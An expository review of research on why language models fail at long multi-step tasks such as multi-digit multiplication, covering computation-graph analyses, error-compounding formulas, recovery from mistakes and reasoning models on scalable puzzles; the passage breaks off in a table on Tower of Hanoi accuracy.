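The longest chain of dependent values runs from 63 through 6, 34 and a final digit to 343, so the depth is five. Apart from the question itself, no row contains more than two values, so the width is two. Both measures grow quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 one-digit multiplications that don't depend on each other, so the graph is at least 16 values wide. The carries and final additions also make it much deeper.

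Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also called *Faith and Fate*, points out that this graph contains a smaller one, the calculation 7 × 4 = 28. If those symbols often appear together in a model's training data, the model can write that line correctly from memory but may still fail to use the 28 correctly in the rest of the problem.

### Three tasks, within the training range and beyond it

The second of the three tasks, after multiplication, was the logic grid puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out details such as who lives in which house and who owns which pet. A well-known example appeared in the magazine Life International in December 1962. It had 15 sentences about five houses, and the solver had to work out who owned the zebra, according to Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025).

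The third task was to choose numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 the best choice is 3 and 5. Dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it, finds this choice without trying every combination. It works from the right and records the best total for each ending of the list, which here gives 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8. Each new total depends only on the next number and the previous two totals. The last total, 8, is the best sum, and a pass from left to right recovers the numbers that produce it.

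Without special training, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers and 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers, according to Dziri (2023) in a summary for the research institute Ai2, also titled *Faith and fate*. Including worked scratchpads in the prompt raised the three-digit figure to 92%, but accuracy on the most complex problems stayed near zero.

To test whether GPT-4 failed because it had seen too few worked examples of these tasks, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with answers, 142,000 dynamic programming problems and 41,000 puzzles. They then repeated the training with scratchpads that spelled out the steps. Both times, the model was nearly perfect on new problems within the training range but failed on problems with wider or deeper graphs.

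When the model was trained to multiply with a scratchpad, its accuracy fell sharply just beyond the problem sizes in its training. Gallagher reads accuracies of 92% to 100% from the paper's charts for products of up to two by three digits, the largest size in that training. Accuracy was much worse for products of two three-digit numbers, though these take only nine one-digit multiplications instead of six. The model had practised each of those multiplications many times, so the drop can't be explained by its not knowing single steps.

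Dziri and colleagues also considered grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and only much later begins to solve other problems of the same task. They kept training GPT-3 well after its accuracy within the training range had stopped rising, but its accuracy outside that range did not improve. The model went through the questions and answers up to 60 times and the scratchpads up to 40 times, whereas the first demonstrations of grokking used thousands of passes over small datasets. The experiment therefore rules out improvement within an ordinary amount of training, but gives little evidence about whether training a hundred times longer would help.

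### Whether the pieces were familiar

If a model joins remembered pieces of calculations, it should do better on problems whose pieces appeared in its training data. To test this, Dziri and colleagues defined a piece as one value in the calculation a model wrote, together with everything that led to it. The piece for the 34 in the example consists of 7, 4, 9, 63, 28, 6 and the 34 itself. The researchers counted how often each piece occurred in the training data. Pieces from correctly answered problems occurred more often than pieces of the same depth from wrongly answered ones.

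This evidence gave the account its name, but part of the difference comes from the counting method. The pieces were taken from the calculation the model wrote, including its mistakes. If the model writes 7 × 9 = 64, that piece can't occur in the training scratchpads, which contain no mistakes, and neither can any later piece built on the 64. Most wrong answers contain at least one such piece, but few correct answers do. A model that followed the multiplication procedure faithfully but occasionally made a random slip would therefore show the same kind of difference.

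A better test would search the training data for the pieces of the correct solution, regardless of what the model wrote. Razeghi and colleagues had come closer to this in a study that found GPT-J was more accurate when multiplying by numbers that were common in its training text. They counted how often the numbers in the questions appeared in that text, so the model's mistakes could not affect the count. However, GPT-J did not write out its steps.

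Even a clean count would show only a correlation. Larger pieces occur less often in training because more digits have to match, and they also give a model more chances to make an error. Comparing pieces of equal depth removes some of this effect, but they can still differ in width.

### Wrong steps and right answers

A mistake in a long calculation can arise in different ways, and Dziri and colleagues sorted each value in the written steps accordingly. These examples all concern the sum 28 + 6 in the middle of 7 × 49:

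| Category | The model writes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28 + 6 = 34 | Correct inputs and a correct sum |
| Local error | 28 + 6 = 35 | Correct inputs but a wrong sum |
| Propagation error | 28 + 5 = 33 | A correct sum with a wrong carry from an earlier step |
| Restoration error | 28 + 5 = 34 | A wrong calculation that ends in the correct value |

Almost all values close to the inputs were fully correct, but the share of fully correct values fell towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. Dziri and colleagues concluded that models can perform single steps, perhaps because they memorized them, but fail to plan and combine several steps.

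The first half of this conclusion follows from the data more clearly than the second. A propagation error is a correct operation on a wrong number, and a person who follows a procedure after one early slip makes the same kind of error. The researchers also had to match what the model wrote to the graph of the correct procedure before they could sort the values. A model that could not arrange the steps would make different mistakes, such as leaving out a partial product or adding the wrong ones together. The categories don't count such mistakes separately, so the figures can't show that planning was the problem. Dziri and colleagues also offered another explanation, a theoretical argument that even small errors make a wrong answer almost certain as problems grow.

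Restoration errors, in which a correct answer follows a wrong step, are harder to reconcile with the view that the model follows an algorithm. For products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, 82.3% of the correct answers came after at least one wrong step. If a model calculates each line from the lines above it, a wrong step should nearly always make the answer wrong. In most of these cases, the final number must have come from somewhere else, such as a memory of the product or a calculation within the network that didn't use the written steps.

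The 82.3% figure covers only correct answers, and when a model rarely completes a long chain without error, a high proportion of its correct answers will have come about in some other way. The figure also isn't typical of all written calculation. When Zhou, Nova and colleagues prompted a model with a fully explained method for addition, every correct answer in their check had correct steps. The difference may be due to the task, since addition needs no partial products, or to how completely the prompt explained each line. The 82.3% is good evidence that the answers in this experiment only partly depended on the written steps, but other formats would need their own check.

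### The first and last digits of a product

Models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the middle ones wrong. To predict which parts of an answer a model might guess without doing the whole calculation, Dziri and colleagues used relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is one digit of the answer, X is part of the question, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. The formula gives 0 if X provides no information about the digit and 1 if X determines it.

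The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of its factors. For example, a number ending in 7 times one ending in 9 always ends in 3. Knowing the last digit of one factor removes about 22% of the uncertainty about the product's last digit, and knowing both removes all of it. The first digit is nearly as easy to predict. A number in the 7,000s times one in the 4,000s lies between 28 and 40 million, so the product begins with 3 in about 93% of cases and with 2 in the rest. The middle digits depend on many pairs of digits and the carries between them, so they can't be worked out from a small part of the question.

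The measure uses only the question and the correct answer, so a model's mistakes can't distort it as they distort the count of familiar pieces. It correctly predicts which digits models get right, but that doesn't prove the models guessed. The rule for the last digit is part of the multiplication procedure, and someone who follows that procedure but makes mistakes with carries would also get the outer digits right more often than the middle ones.

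The internal activity of GPT-3 and GPT-4 could have shown whether they were matching fragments of calculations seen in training, but Dziri and colleagues had no access to it. Later researchers trained small transformers that they could examine. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks with two layers each, trained on the same 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The first learned from questions and answers alone. The second began with written steps, which the researchers removed a few tokens at a time until only the answer remained.

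The second network solved every test problem. The first solved fewer than 1%, although it got about 81% of individual digits right. It learned the first digit and the last two early, then the third from the end, but never learned the four in between. A network with 12 layers did no better. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) also found that transformers learned digits from both ends at once when multiplying numbers of 40 or 50 digits by a single digit.

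Bai and colleagues found something close to a computation graph inside the successful network. Attention in the first layer picked out pairs of digits, and the network stored information about their products at various earlier tokens. The second layer collected the products it needed for each digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, it used the products of the three pairs that contribute hundreds and of the pairs that could send a carry. There are about 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and the training examples covered only one in a thousand, so memorizing whole products can't explain the network's success.

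The unsuccessful network had not formed these connections. Bai and colleagues then added a second training objective, predicting the running total behind each digit, including the carry. This alone raised accuracy to 99% without any written steps. The outer-digit pattern therefore resulted from the training method, not from a limit on what a transformer of that size can compute. However, all of these problems multiplied four-digit numbers, and a network that contains the right graph for four-digit numbers need not contain a procedure for five-digit ones.

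### What counts as a match

Dziri and colleagues did not define how close a match had to be. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines a match in a way that researchers can check against a set of training examples.

A learner may swap one fragment of a calculation for another if it has seen both lead to the same answer. Someone who sees only questions and answers, and doesn't know what the symbols mean, could learn that 2 × 6 + 5 and 3 × 4 + 5 both give 17, and that 2 × 6 + 9 gives 21. They could then guess that 3 × 4 + 9 gives 21 by replacing 2 × 6 with 3 × 4, without ever calculating 12.

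In the formal version, two fragments are equivalent if swapping them left the answer unchanged in at least k contexts in the training data and changed it in none. A larger k means stronger evidence that the fragments are equivalent. The coverage of a training set is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training example through a chain of such swaps. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within this coverage, so they can say before a test which problems pattern matching could solve.

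They tested the definition on an artificial task with 50 symbols. A random table turned the first two symbols into a hidden intermediate one, and a second random table turned that and a third symbol into the answer:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The training problems used 1,750 entries from each table, or 70%. The main test problems used only those entries, in new combinations. Transformers trained on answers alone began to solve all of these problems once they had seen about 20,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. A learner that could see the hidden symbol would need only the 3,500 table entries.

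With 10,000 training examples, accuracy on each test problem depended on how many contexts supported the necessary swap. Problems with little support improved late or not at all, even after 50,000 passes through the data. This showed under controlled conditions what Dziri and colleagues had inferred from their counts, that success depended on how often the training data showed fragments behaving alike. Support was counted in the training data, not in the models' outputs, so the models' mistakes could not have created the effect. Chang and colleagues also proved that the amount of data such a learner needs grows roughly as n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) for n symbols. In experiments the exponent was 2.26, and it changed little between models of 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

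On problems outside the coverage, the models did no better than chance. That result is less informative than it may seem, because those problems used random table entries that the models had never seen, and no learner could have worked them out. In multiplication, by contrast, a model that has the multiplication table and the rule for carrying has all it needs for numbers of any size.

When the models had to write the intermediate symbols before the answer, tasks with two, three and five steps all needed about the same amount of data. For three steps, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Each line was then a separate lookup, and the model no longer had to infer from final answers which fragments act alike. This weakens the case for applying the theory to GPT-3's scratchpads, because a scratchpad for long multiplication shows the model each one-digit operation directly, and the training data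 contain all of these operations.

One obstacle remained even when models wrote out their steps. In another task, the second symbol helped determine the intermediate symbol and also affected the answer directly, so two fragments with the same intermediate result were interchangeable only if they also shared that second symbol. Models didn't fully master this task even when the training data contained nearly all combinations, and their internal representation of an intermediate result partly depended on how they had reached it. Multiplication has this structure throughout. Both 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 make 12, but in a long multiplication the 2 also multiplies other digits, so replacing one pair with the other changes the rest of the calculation. This may be one reason multiplication is harder for these models than addition, although Chang and colleagues did not test it on arithmetic.

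Matching, as defined, applies only to problems of a fixed length, so it can't solve longer ones. To solve a longer problem, a model has to apply an operation it learned at one position to a new one. Chang and colleagues list this as a separate kind of generalization, which their tasks excluded by using a different random table for each step. Failure on larger products is consistent with a model that only matches fragments, but it is equally consistent with a model that has learned the operations and can't yet apply them at new positions.

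### Other ways of writing out a multiplication

Dziri and colleagues tried several wordings for their scratchpads but left testing other step orders to later work. Gallagher raises a related objection. In 2024 McLeish and colleagues found that encoding each digit's place value let transformers add much longer numbers than those in training, but did not improve multiplication as much. If fragment matching were a general limit of transformers, it is hard to see why changing how a model represents position would remove it for addition but not for multiplication.

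Even the spacing between digits can affect whether a model learns to multiply. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out steps. They trained only one model without spaces, and it solved 1% of the problems. Of the three trained with a space between adjacent digits, the best solved 89% and the other two 80% and 78%. A transformer predicts each token from its activity at the token before. The researchers propose that, without spaces, the activity at one digit has to both represent that digit and prepare the next, whereas a space has no value to represent, so the network can use its position for the calculation. They have not yet separated this explanation from others, such as the extra computation that additional tokens allow.

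The researchers found where the best model represented the carry. At the space before each digit of the answer, the model's activity formed a ring, with position on the ring corresponding to the size of the carry. To test whether the model used it, they replaced the activity at one such space with activity from another problem whose column had the same sum, or nearly so, but a different carry. For one middle column, this changed the digit to the one implied by the other carry in up to 84% of cases, even though the last layer still had access to the rest of the original problem. The remaining mistakes were almost always off by one, consistent with a small error in reading the position on the ring. This does not resemble a search for remembered products. However, the researchers made problems with many carries more common in the training data, and they tested only four-digit factors.

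A scratchpad can contain a step that is too large. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a small model multiplied 983 by 43 by splitting the numbers into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It found partial products such as 36,000, 2,700 and 3,200 correctly. The format then required it to add up all the partial products, as many as nine in some problems, in a single line with no intermediate totals. It usually failed at this step, which few people could do in one go either, and its overall score on multi-digit multiplication was 0.0%. That score, based only on final answers, does not show that the model had learned the earlier steps.

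The most radical change of layout replaces the line of text with a grid. Zichao Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that multiplication seems to require connections between distant digits only because researchers write it in one dimension. He writes the numbers in binary and puts the product of every pair of digits in a cell of the grid. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, each of the grid's four cells contains a 1. The diagonals add up to 1, 2 and 1, and carrying turns these totals into 1001, which is binary for 9.

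All of this can be done through local moves. At each step, the values move one cell along their diagonals towards the first column. There, each cell keeps the remainder after division by two and passes the carry to its neighbour. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from single steps of calculations with two to six binary digits. A program then applied the network repeatedly until nothing changed. It made no mistakes in any test, up to numbers of 4,096 binary digits, and all ten versions with different random starting points succeeded.

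Much of the calculation is done in advance, because the grid already contains every one-digit product. The network takes as input only a cell and its immediate neighbours, so it has no information about the size of the grid and can't learn a rule that depends on it. Similarly, models with the inductive scratchpad could not learn a rule that depended on the number of earlier steps. Rounding after every step also keeps small inaccuracies from building up.

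A model can fail as Dziri and colleagues' fragment account predicts, but for a different reason. On the same grid, transformers also learned to predict single steps with 100% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to zero when the program applied them repeatedly to larger grids. The program did the combining, so the failure doesn't show that the transformers had memorized single steps and couldn't combine them. Wei's explanation is that attention spreads over more cells in a larger grid, so weights that worked at the trained sizes no longer pick out the right cells.

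Graph depth need not be a barrier for transformers either. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (Ito, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that evaluates expressions in brackets, such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). The model counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, replaces each with its value and repeats the process until a single value remains. After training on expressions of depth one and two, it was correct at every depth tested. The researchers built in the bracket counting and the repetition, so the model had to learn little more than how to evaluate one level, whereas Dziri and colleagues' GPT-3 had to learn the whole procedure from text.

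From these failures, Dziri argued more broadly in her summary that step-by-step solutions can't overcome the difficulty, because these models write one token after another without an overall view of the task. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. Mamba, a type of recurrent network that also writes one token at a time, learned from written multiplication steps that included calls to an external tool. The training problems had a first factor of at most 20 digits, but with enough training the model was perfect on numbers of up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. Producing text in sequence was therefore not the obstacle, but the architecture still made a difference, since transformers trained on the same steps with the same tool generally did worse on long problems.

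## How small errors accumulate over many steps

A model that follows the right procedure can still fail on long problems, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. Dziri and colleagues offered this as a second explanation for their results and supported it with two mathematical propositions about such a model. Their other explanation was that models match remembered fragments, and a model that only does this has no general procedure.

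### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and the answer is right only if every step is. The first step is correct with probability 1 − e, the first two are both correct with probability (1 − e) × (1 − e), and for n steps

accuracy = (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | Accuracy after 20 steps | After 100 steps | Steps until accuracy drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
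| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

A model that gets 95% of its steps right scores close to zero on problems with 100 steps, because a single wrong step can make the final answer wrong. A near-zero score on long problems therefore doesn't by itself prove that the model lacks the procedure.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same for every step and at every problem length, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. If errors are not independent, accuracy can be very different. A model that got every step wrong in one problem out of 100 and every step right in the others would also have an error rate of 1% per step, but its accuracy would be 99% at any length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the formula only as a baseline. Its general version gives each step t its own rate λₜ, the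 chance of a first failure at that step if none has occurred before. Accuracy is then the product (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ), and researchers have to measure how λₜ changes from step to step.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. In a well-known version of the argument, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, every token is a step, so a model that writes one token after another is bound to fail on long outputs. The paper objects that most tokens are easy and only k of the n tokens are hard. If the hard tokens have an error rate a and the others a much lower rate b, then

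accuracy ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Accuracy falls slowly with length when most of the added tokens are easy. In long addition, though, each extra digit adds another carry and more digits to copy, so the number of hard tokens grows with the length of the problem.

### Two propositions about width and depth

The first proposition by Dziri and colleagues covers steps that don't depend on each other. To multiply 4,213 by 687, one can multiply 4,213 by 7, by 8 and by 6 separately and then add the shifted results. The proposition assumes that the model gets each of these n products wrong with the same probability ε, that the mistakes are independent, and that the final addition is always perfect. It also assumes that wrong products rarely add up to the right total by accident. If the chance of such an accident is below cₙ, then

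accuracy < (1 − ε)ⁿ + cₙ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ).

The first term is the chance that every product is right, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The second is the chance that at least one product is wrong but the answer is still right. In multiplication, cₙ also shrinks towards zero, so accuracy does too.

The second proposition covers an operation that the model applies repeatedly to its own result. Multiplying a long number by a single digit works like this, because each step passes a carry to the next. A mistake in one step gives the next step a wrong starting value, and the proposition assumes that the next step then produces the correct result with a probability of at most c.

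Dziri and colleagues write in the informal statements of both propositions that the probability of a wrong answer "decreases" exponentially with n. This is a slip, because their proofs show that the probability increases.

Neither proposition depends on how a transformer works. Dziri and colleagues note that both apply to any system that performs reasoning tasks well but imperfectly, including a person with pencil and paper. Both describe what happens as n grows without limit. With an error rate of one in a million, accuracy would still be about 90% after 100,000 steps. So whether compounding explains failures on ten-digit sums or four-word lists depends on the error rates of actual models.

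### What recovery changes

Let sₙ be the probability that the model has the correct value after n steps. It can get there by starting from a correct value and making no mistake, or by starting from a wrong one and recovering:

sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

Accuracy, s, stops changing when the model loses correct values as often as it regains them. With an error rate e and a recovery chance c, this means e × s = c × (1 − s), so s = c/(c + e). If the error rate is 1% and the recovery chance is 9%, accuracy levels off at 0.09/0.10, or 90%, however long the problem is. The next table keeps the error rate at 1% and varies the recovery chance.

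| Steps | No recovery | c = 0.1% | c = 1% | c = 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 57% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 50% | 90% |

In the proposition, c is an upper limit on the chance of recovery, so accuracy can tend to at most c/(c + e). The conclusion that accuracy approaches zero holds only if c is far smaller than e.

Dziri and colleagues argue that the chance c that a step corrects an earlier mistake is small compared with the chance e that a step introduces one, because they expect a model to recover only by luck. If a mistake is equally likely to produce any of the possible values, c is roughly e divided by the number of values, which is tiny when the values are large numbers. Parity is an exception because its state has only two values, so a second mistake always restores the right one. In that case c equals e, and accuracy settles at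 50%, the same as guessing.

In some tasks, a mistake can also be harmless. In the task of choosing numbers that aren't neighbours, the correct running totals for the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2 are 2, 5, 5, 7 and 8, working from the right. If a model writes 1 instead of 2 for the first total, the second is still 5, because taking the 5 is better either way, and the remaining totals also come out right. The proof defines the model's state as the whole record of totals, so by that definition this model has not recovered, even though its answer is correct. Dziri and colleagues found many correct values that followed from wrong calculations, both on this task and on the logic puzzles. They interpreted these values as signs of memorization, but under the second proposition the values count as recoveries, which suggests that c was not negligible.

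A model may also recover deliberately, by noticing a mistake and going back. *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such corrections as routine in current models. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models that check their own reasoning without outside feedback don't consistently improve it and sometimes make it worse. The scratchpads of 2021 and 2022 had no line for corrections, so models probably seldom recovered from mistakes in the long additions they wrote in that format.

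### Accuracy per word on longer lists

A constant error rate makes a prediction that is easy to check. If accuracy is (1 − e)ⁿ, its nth root should be the same at every length. When Zhou, Schärli and colleagues had a model join the last letters of words, chain-of-thought prompting reached 84.2% on four words and 31.8% on 12. The fourth root of 84.2% is about 0.96 and the twelfth root of 31.8% about 0.91, so accuracy per word fell. The same calculation for the other lengths, and for least-to-most prompting, gives these error rates:

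| Words in the list | Error per word, chain of thought | Error per word, least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 8.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| 12 | 9.1% | 2.5% |

With a constant error of 4.2% per word, the chain-of-thought prompt would have reached about 60% on 12 words, nearly twice its actual score.

The error rate probably rose because the model joined all the letters at once in the last step. It rose much less with least-to-most prompting, which added only one letter at a time.

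But each letter must also have become harder to place as the string grew. If joining 12 letters failed more often than joining four only because there were more letters, the error per word would have stayed constant. In one failure the researchers printed, the model listed g, s, g, y, e, y, e, o, w, d, s and t correctly but left out the second e when it joined them. It may have lost its place among the repeated letters, much as GPT-3 did when it copied rows of identical digits.

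Accuracy on short lists was also a poor predictor of how quickly accuracy fell as lists got longer. With four exemplars, code-davinci-002 scored 88.6% on four-word lists and the related text-davinci-002 scored 87%. On 12-word lists, code-davinci-002 scored 37.4% and text-davinci-002 scored 14%, although the 14% comes from only 100 lists.

These error rates are calculated from final answers, so they average over whatever went wrong. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) fits a separate error rate for each input length in a counting task, and warns that even a good fit does not establish that mistakes are independent. Researchers have to look at the individual steps to establish that.

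### Where the mistakes occur

Anil and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the scratchpad on parity problems against the number of steps written so far, with a separate curve for each input length. If mistakes only accumulated, the first five steps should be as accurate on a string of 40 bits as on one of 15, because the model has had equally few chances to make one. Their fine-tuned models were accurate on early steps when the string was within the training range, but inaccurate on the same steps when it was longer. Compounding can't explain these early errors, because the longer input raised the error rate before any mistakes could build up.

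The curve for the coin stories looked quite different because the error rate of the model fine-tuned with exemplars stayed roughly constant across steps, as the compounding formula describes. This is good evidence that the model applied the same rule equally reliably throughout the solution. Both tasks are parity, so the calculation itself did not cause the difference. The cause may have been the numbers and names in the coin stories, or the exemplars.

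The long additions of Zhou, Nova and colleagues showed a third pattern, in which the first error usually came in an early step. If every step had the same small error rate, first errors would be spread almost evenly over the solution. Here the steps apparently became easier as the lists of remaining digits got shorter.

Their error counts fit this explanation. The model miscopied the remaining digits of the second number in about 2.1% of all sums and calculated a new carry wrongly in only 0.2%. Copying was therefore the greater risk, and the amount of copying grows faster than the number of steps. A five-digit number requires the model to copy 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 remaining digits in total, while a 19-digit number requires 171. Since each sum has two numbers, one error in about 3,400 copied digits would account for the 9.5% of 19-digit sums that the model got wrong. The error rate may therefore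 be constant per copied digit, even though it isn't constant per step, but the researchers did not test this directly.

Later studies have found both constant and changing error rates. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examined long additions, typically of 75 digits, that each contained exactly 15 "close carries", a type of column that often caused mistakes. It used each model's overall score to set a single error probability, then predicted how many close carries the model would get right before its first mistake. The prediction matched well for some models, as expected if they had the same independent chance of error at every close carry.

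*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) compared the same steps in calculations that used lists of different lengths. Steps 19 to 24 produced 14 first errors when the list had 24 entries and 100 when it had 48. Most of these errors, 11 of the 14 and 74 of the 100, could have come from using an entry one or two places away from the right one. Some of those matches must be coincidences, because many wrong values also matched entries five or six places away. The model also wrote more reasoning for the longer list, so either the longer list or the extra reasoning could have made the right entry harder to find.

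The kind of mistake can also change with length. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) had models follow arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but the share caused by skipping a step or using the wrong value rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the procedures grew longer. The mix would have stayed about the same if longer procedures only gave models more chances to make the same mistakes.

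### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of the compounding view outside school arithmetic. To measure only how well models carry out a plan, the researchers gave them the plan and the numbers it required. The prompt contained a dictionary that gave each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user sent one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the totals are 88, 57 and −7.

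The researchers tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. The models were also nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding two numbers alone, so the difficulty came from combining these operations with a running total.

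Sinha and colleagues marked a turn correct if the model correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't count again. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on, which rules out a constant error rate.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this problem. But when more of the earlier answers were wrong, accuracy at turn 100 was lower, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow many mistakes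 with more mistakes. In a separate test with Gemma models, writing out chains of thought did not remove the effect.

This finding bears on whether the models followed an algorithm or matched surface patterns. Updating the total requires only the previous total and the new number, so whether the total was right 50 turns earlier should not affect how well a model does the update. It did affect the models, even though they could perform each operation, because their answers depended partly on what the surrounding text looked like. They may still have had a procedure that the surrounding text made less reliable.

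Self-conditioning also can't explain a model's first mistake, because its record contains no mistakes until then. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found a similar dependence in written reasoning, with errors in 3.1% of steps after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, but it notes that the chance of finishing without any error depends only on the error rates after a correct history. Qwen3-32B's early failures must therefore have had another cause. For its accuracy to fall below half by turn 15, its error rate had to average at least 4.5% per turn, yet its first turn was nearly always right. Its error rate apparently rose before it had made any mistakes. Self-conditioning does reduce the chance of recovering from a mistake, which is c in the recovery formula.

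Attempts to increase that chance had mixed results. When Sinha and colleagues told the models to check their earlier total at every turn, Gemma models improved at first but ran out of room for text sooner. Qwen models that reason before answering hardly improved, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked much better. This works here because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. The inductive scratchpad is similar in that it hides all but the last step.

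Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words models could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. No model managed more than six without written reasoning, but with it GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The test involved sums, which can be computed in any order, so the researchers repeated it with products of small matrices, which generally require more sequential work. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, and did much better with it.

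Reasoning does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake, though. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the prompts of 11 models. Accuracy fell by 10% to 20%, and the new solutions tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, even when the models had correctly judged the earlier attempt to be wrong. The two studies may differ because a failed solution suggests a wrong method, while a wrong total in the running-sum task is only a number.

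Models can still keep error rates low over long calculations. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model worked through MD5, a standard procedure that turns data into a short code, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier results. At an error rate of 1% per call, it would have succeeded about 14% of the time. The researchers made it reliable by having it repeat the basic operations and keep the most common result, which lowers the error rate of each step.

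## Models trained by reward to reason at length

The scratchpads of 2021 and the worked examples of 2022 gave models a format for their steps. Developers of reasoning models leave the format open and use reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. The model can try an approach, check it, go back, or rewrite the problem in an easier form. If the earlier failures came from imitating prescribed steps, this training might remove them.

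Training on prescribed steps can do harm. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* examines a star-shaped graph, with several arms of equal length running from a centre. The model receives the connections in random order and has to write out the arm that ends at a given point. Only the first step requires a choice. In standard training the model sees the correct text up to each point, so it can predict every later step by looking up one connection. It learns this lookup but chooses the first step no better than chance. Hiding some of the earlier steps during training made small versions of the task learnable.

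A model trained by reward isn't given the correct earlier steps and gets no reward for a wrong first step. But it can learn from reward only if some of its attempts succeed. Long reasoning also fills the text with old notes. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) trained small transformers to imitate a search for Sudoku solutions. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a summary solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed beyond a certain length of text.

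### Puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose rules stay the same as they grow:

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, moving only forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
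| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in proportion to n |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, while the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds scored close to zero.

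Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Until then, their text showed them exploring different solutions. On easy puzzles they often found the solution early and then tried wrong alternatives, and on harder ones they found it only after several wrong attempts.

In Tower of Hanoi, compounding errors alone would produce a sudden collapse. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so at a constant error rate per move it roughly squares the accuracy:

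| Disks | Moves | Accuracy at 0.2% error per move | Accuracy at 1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 93% |
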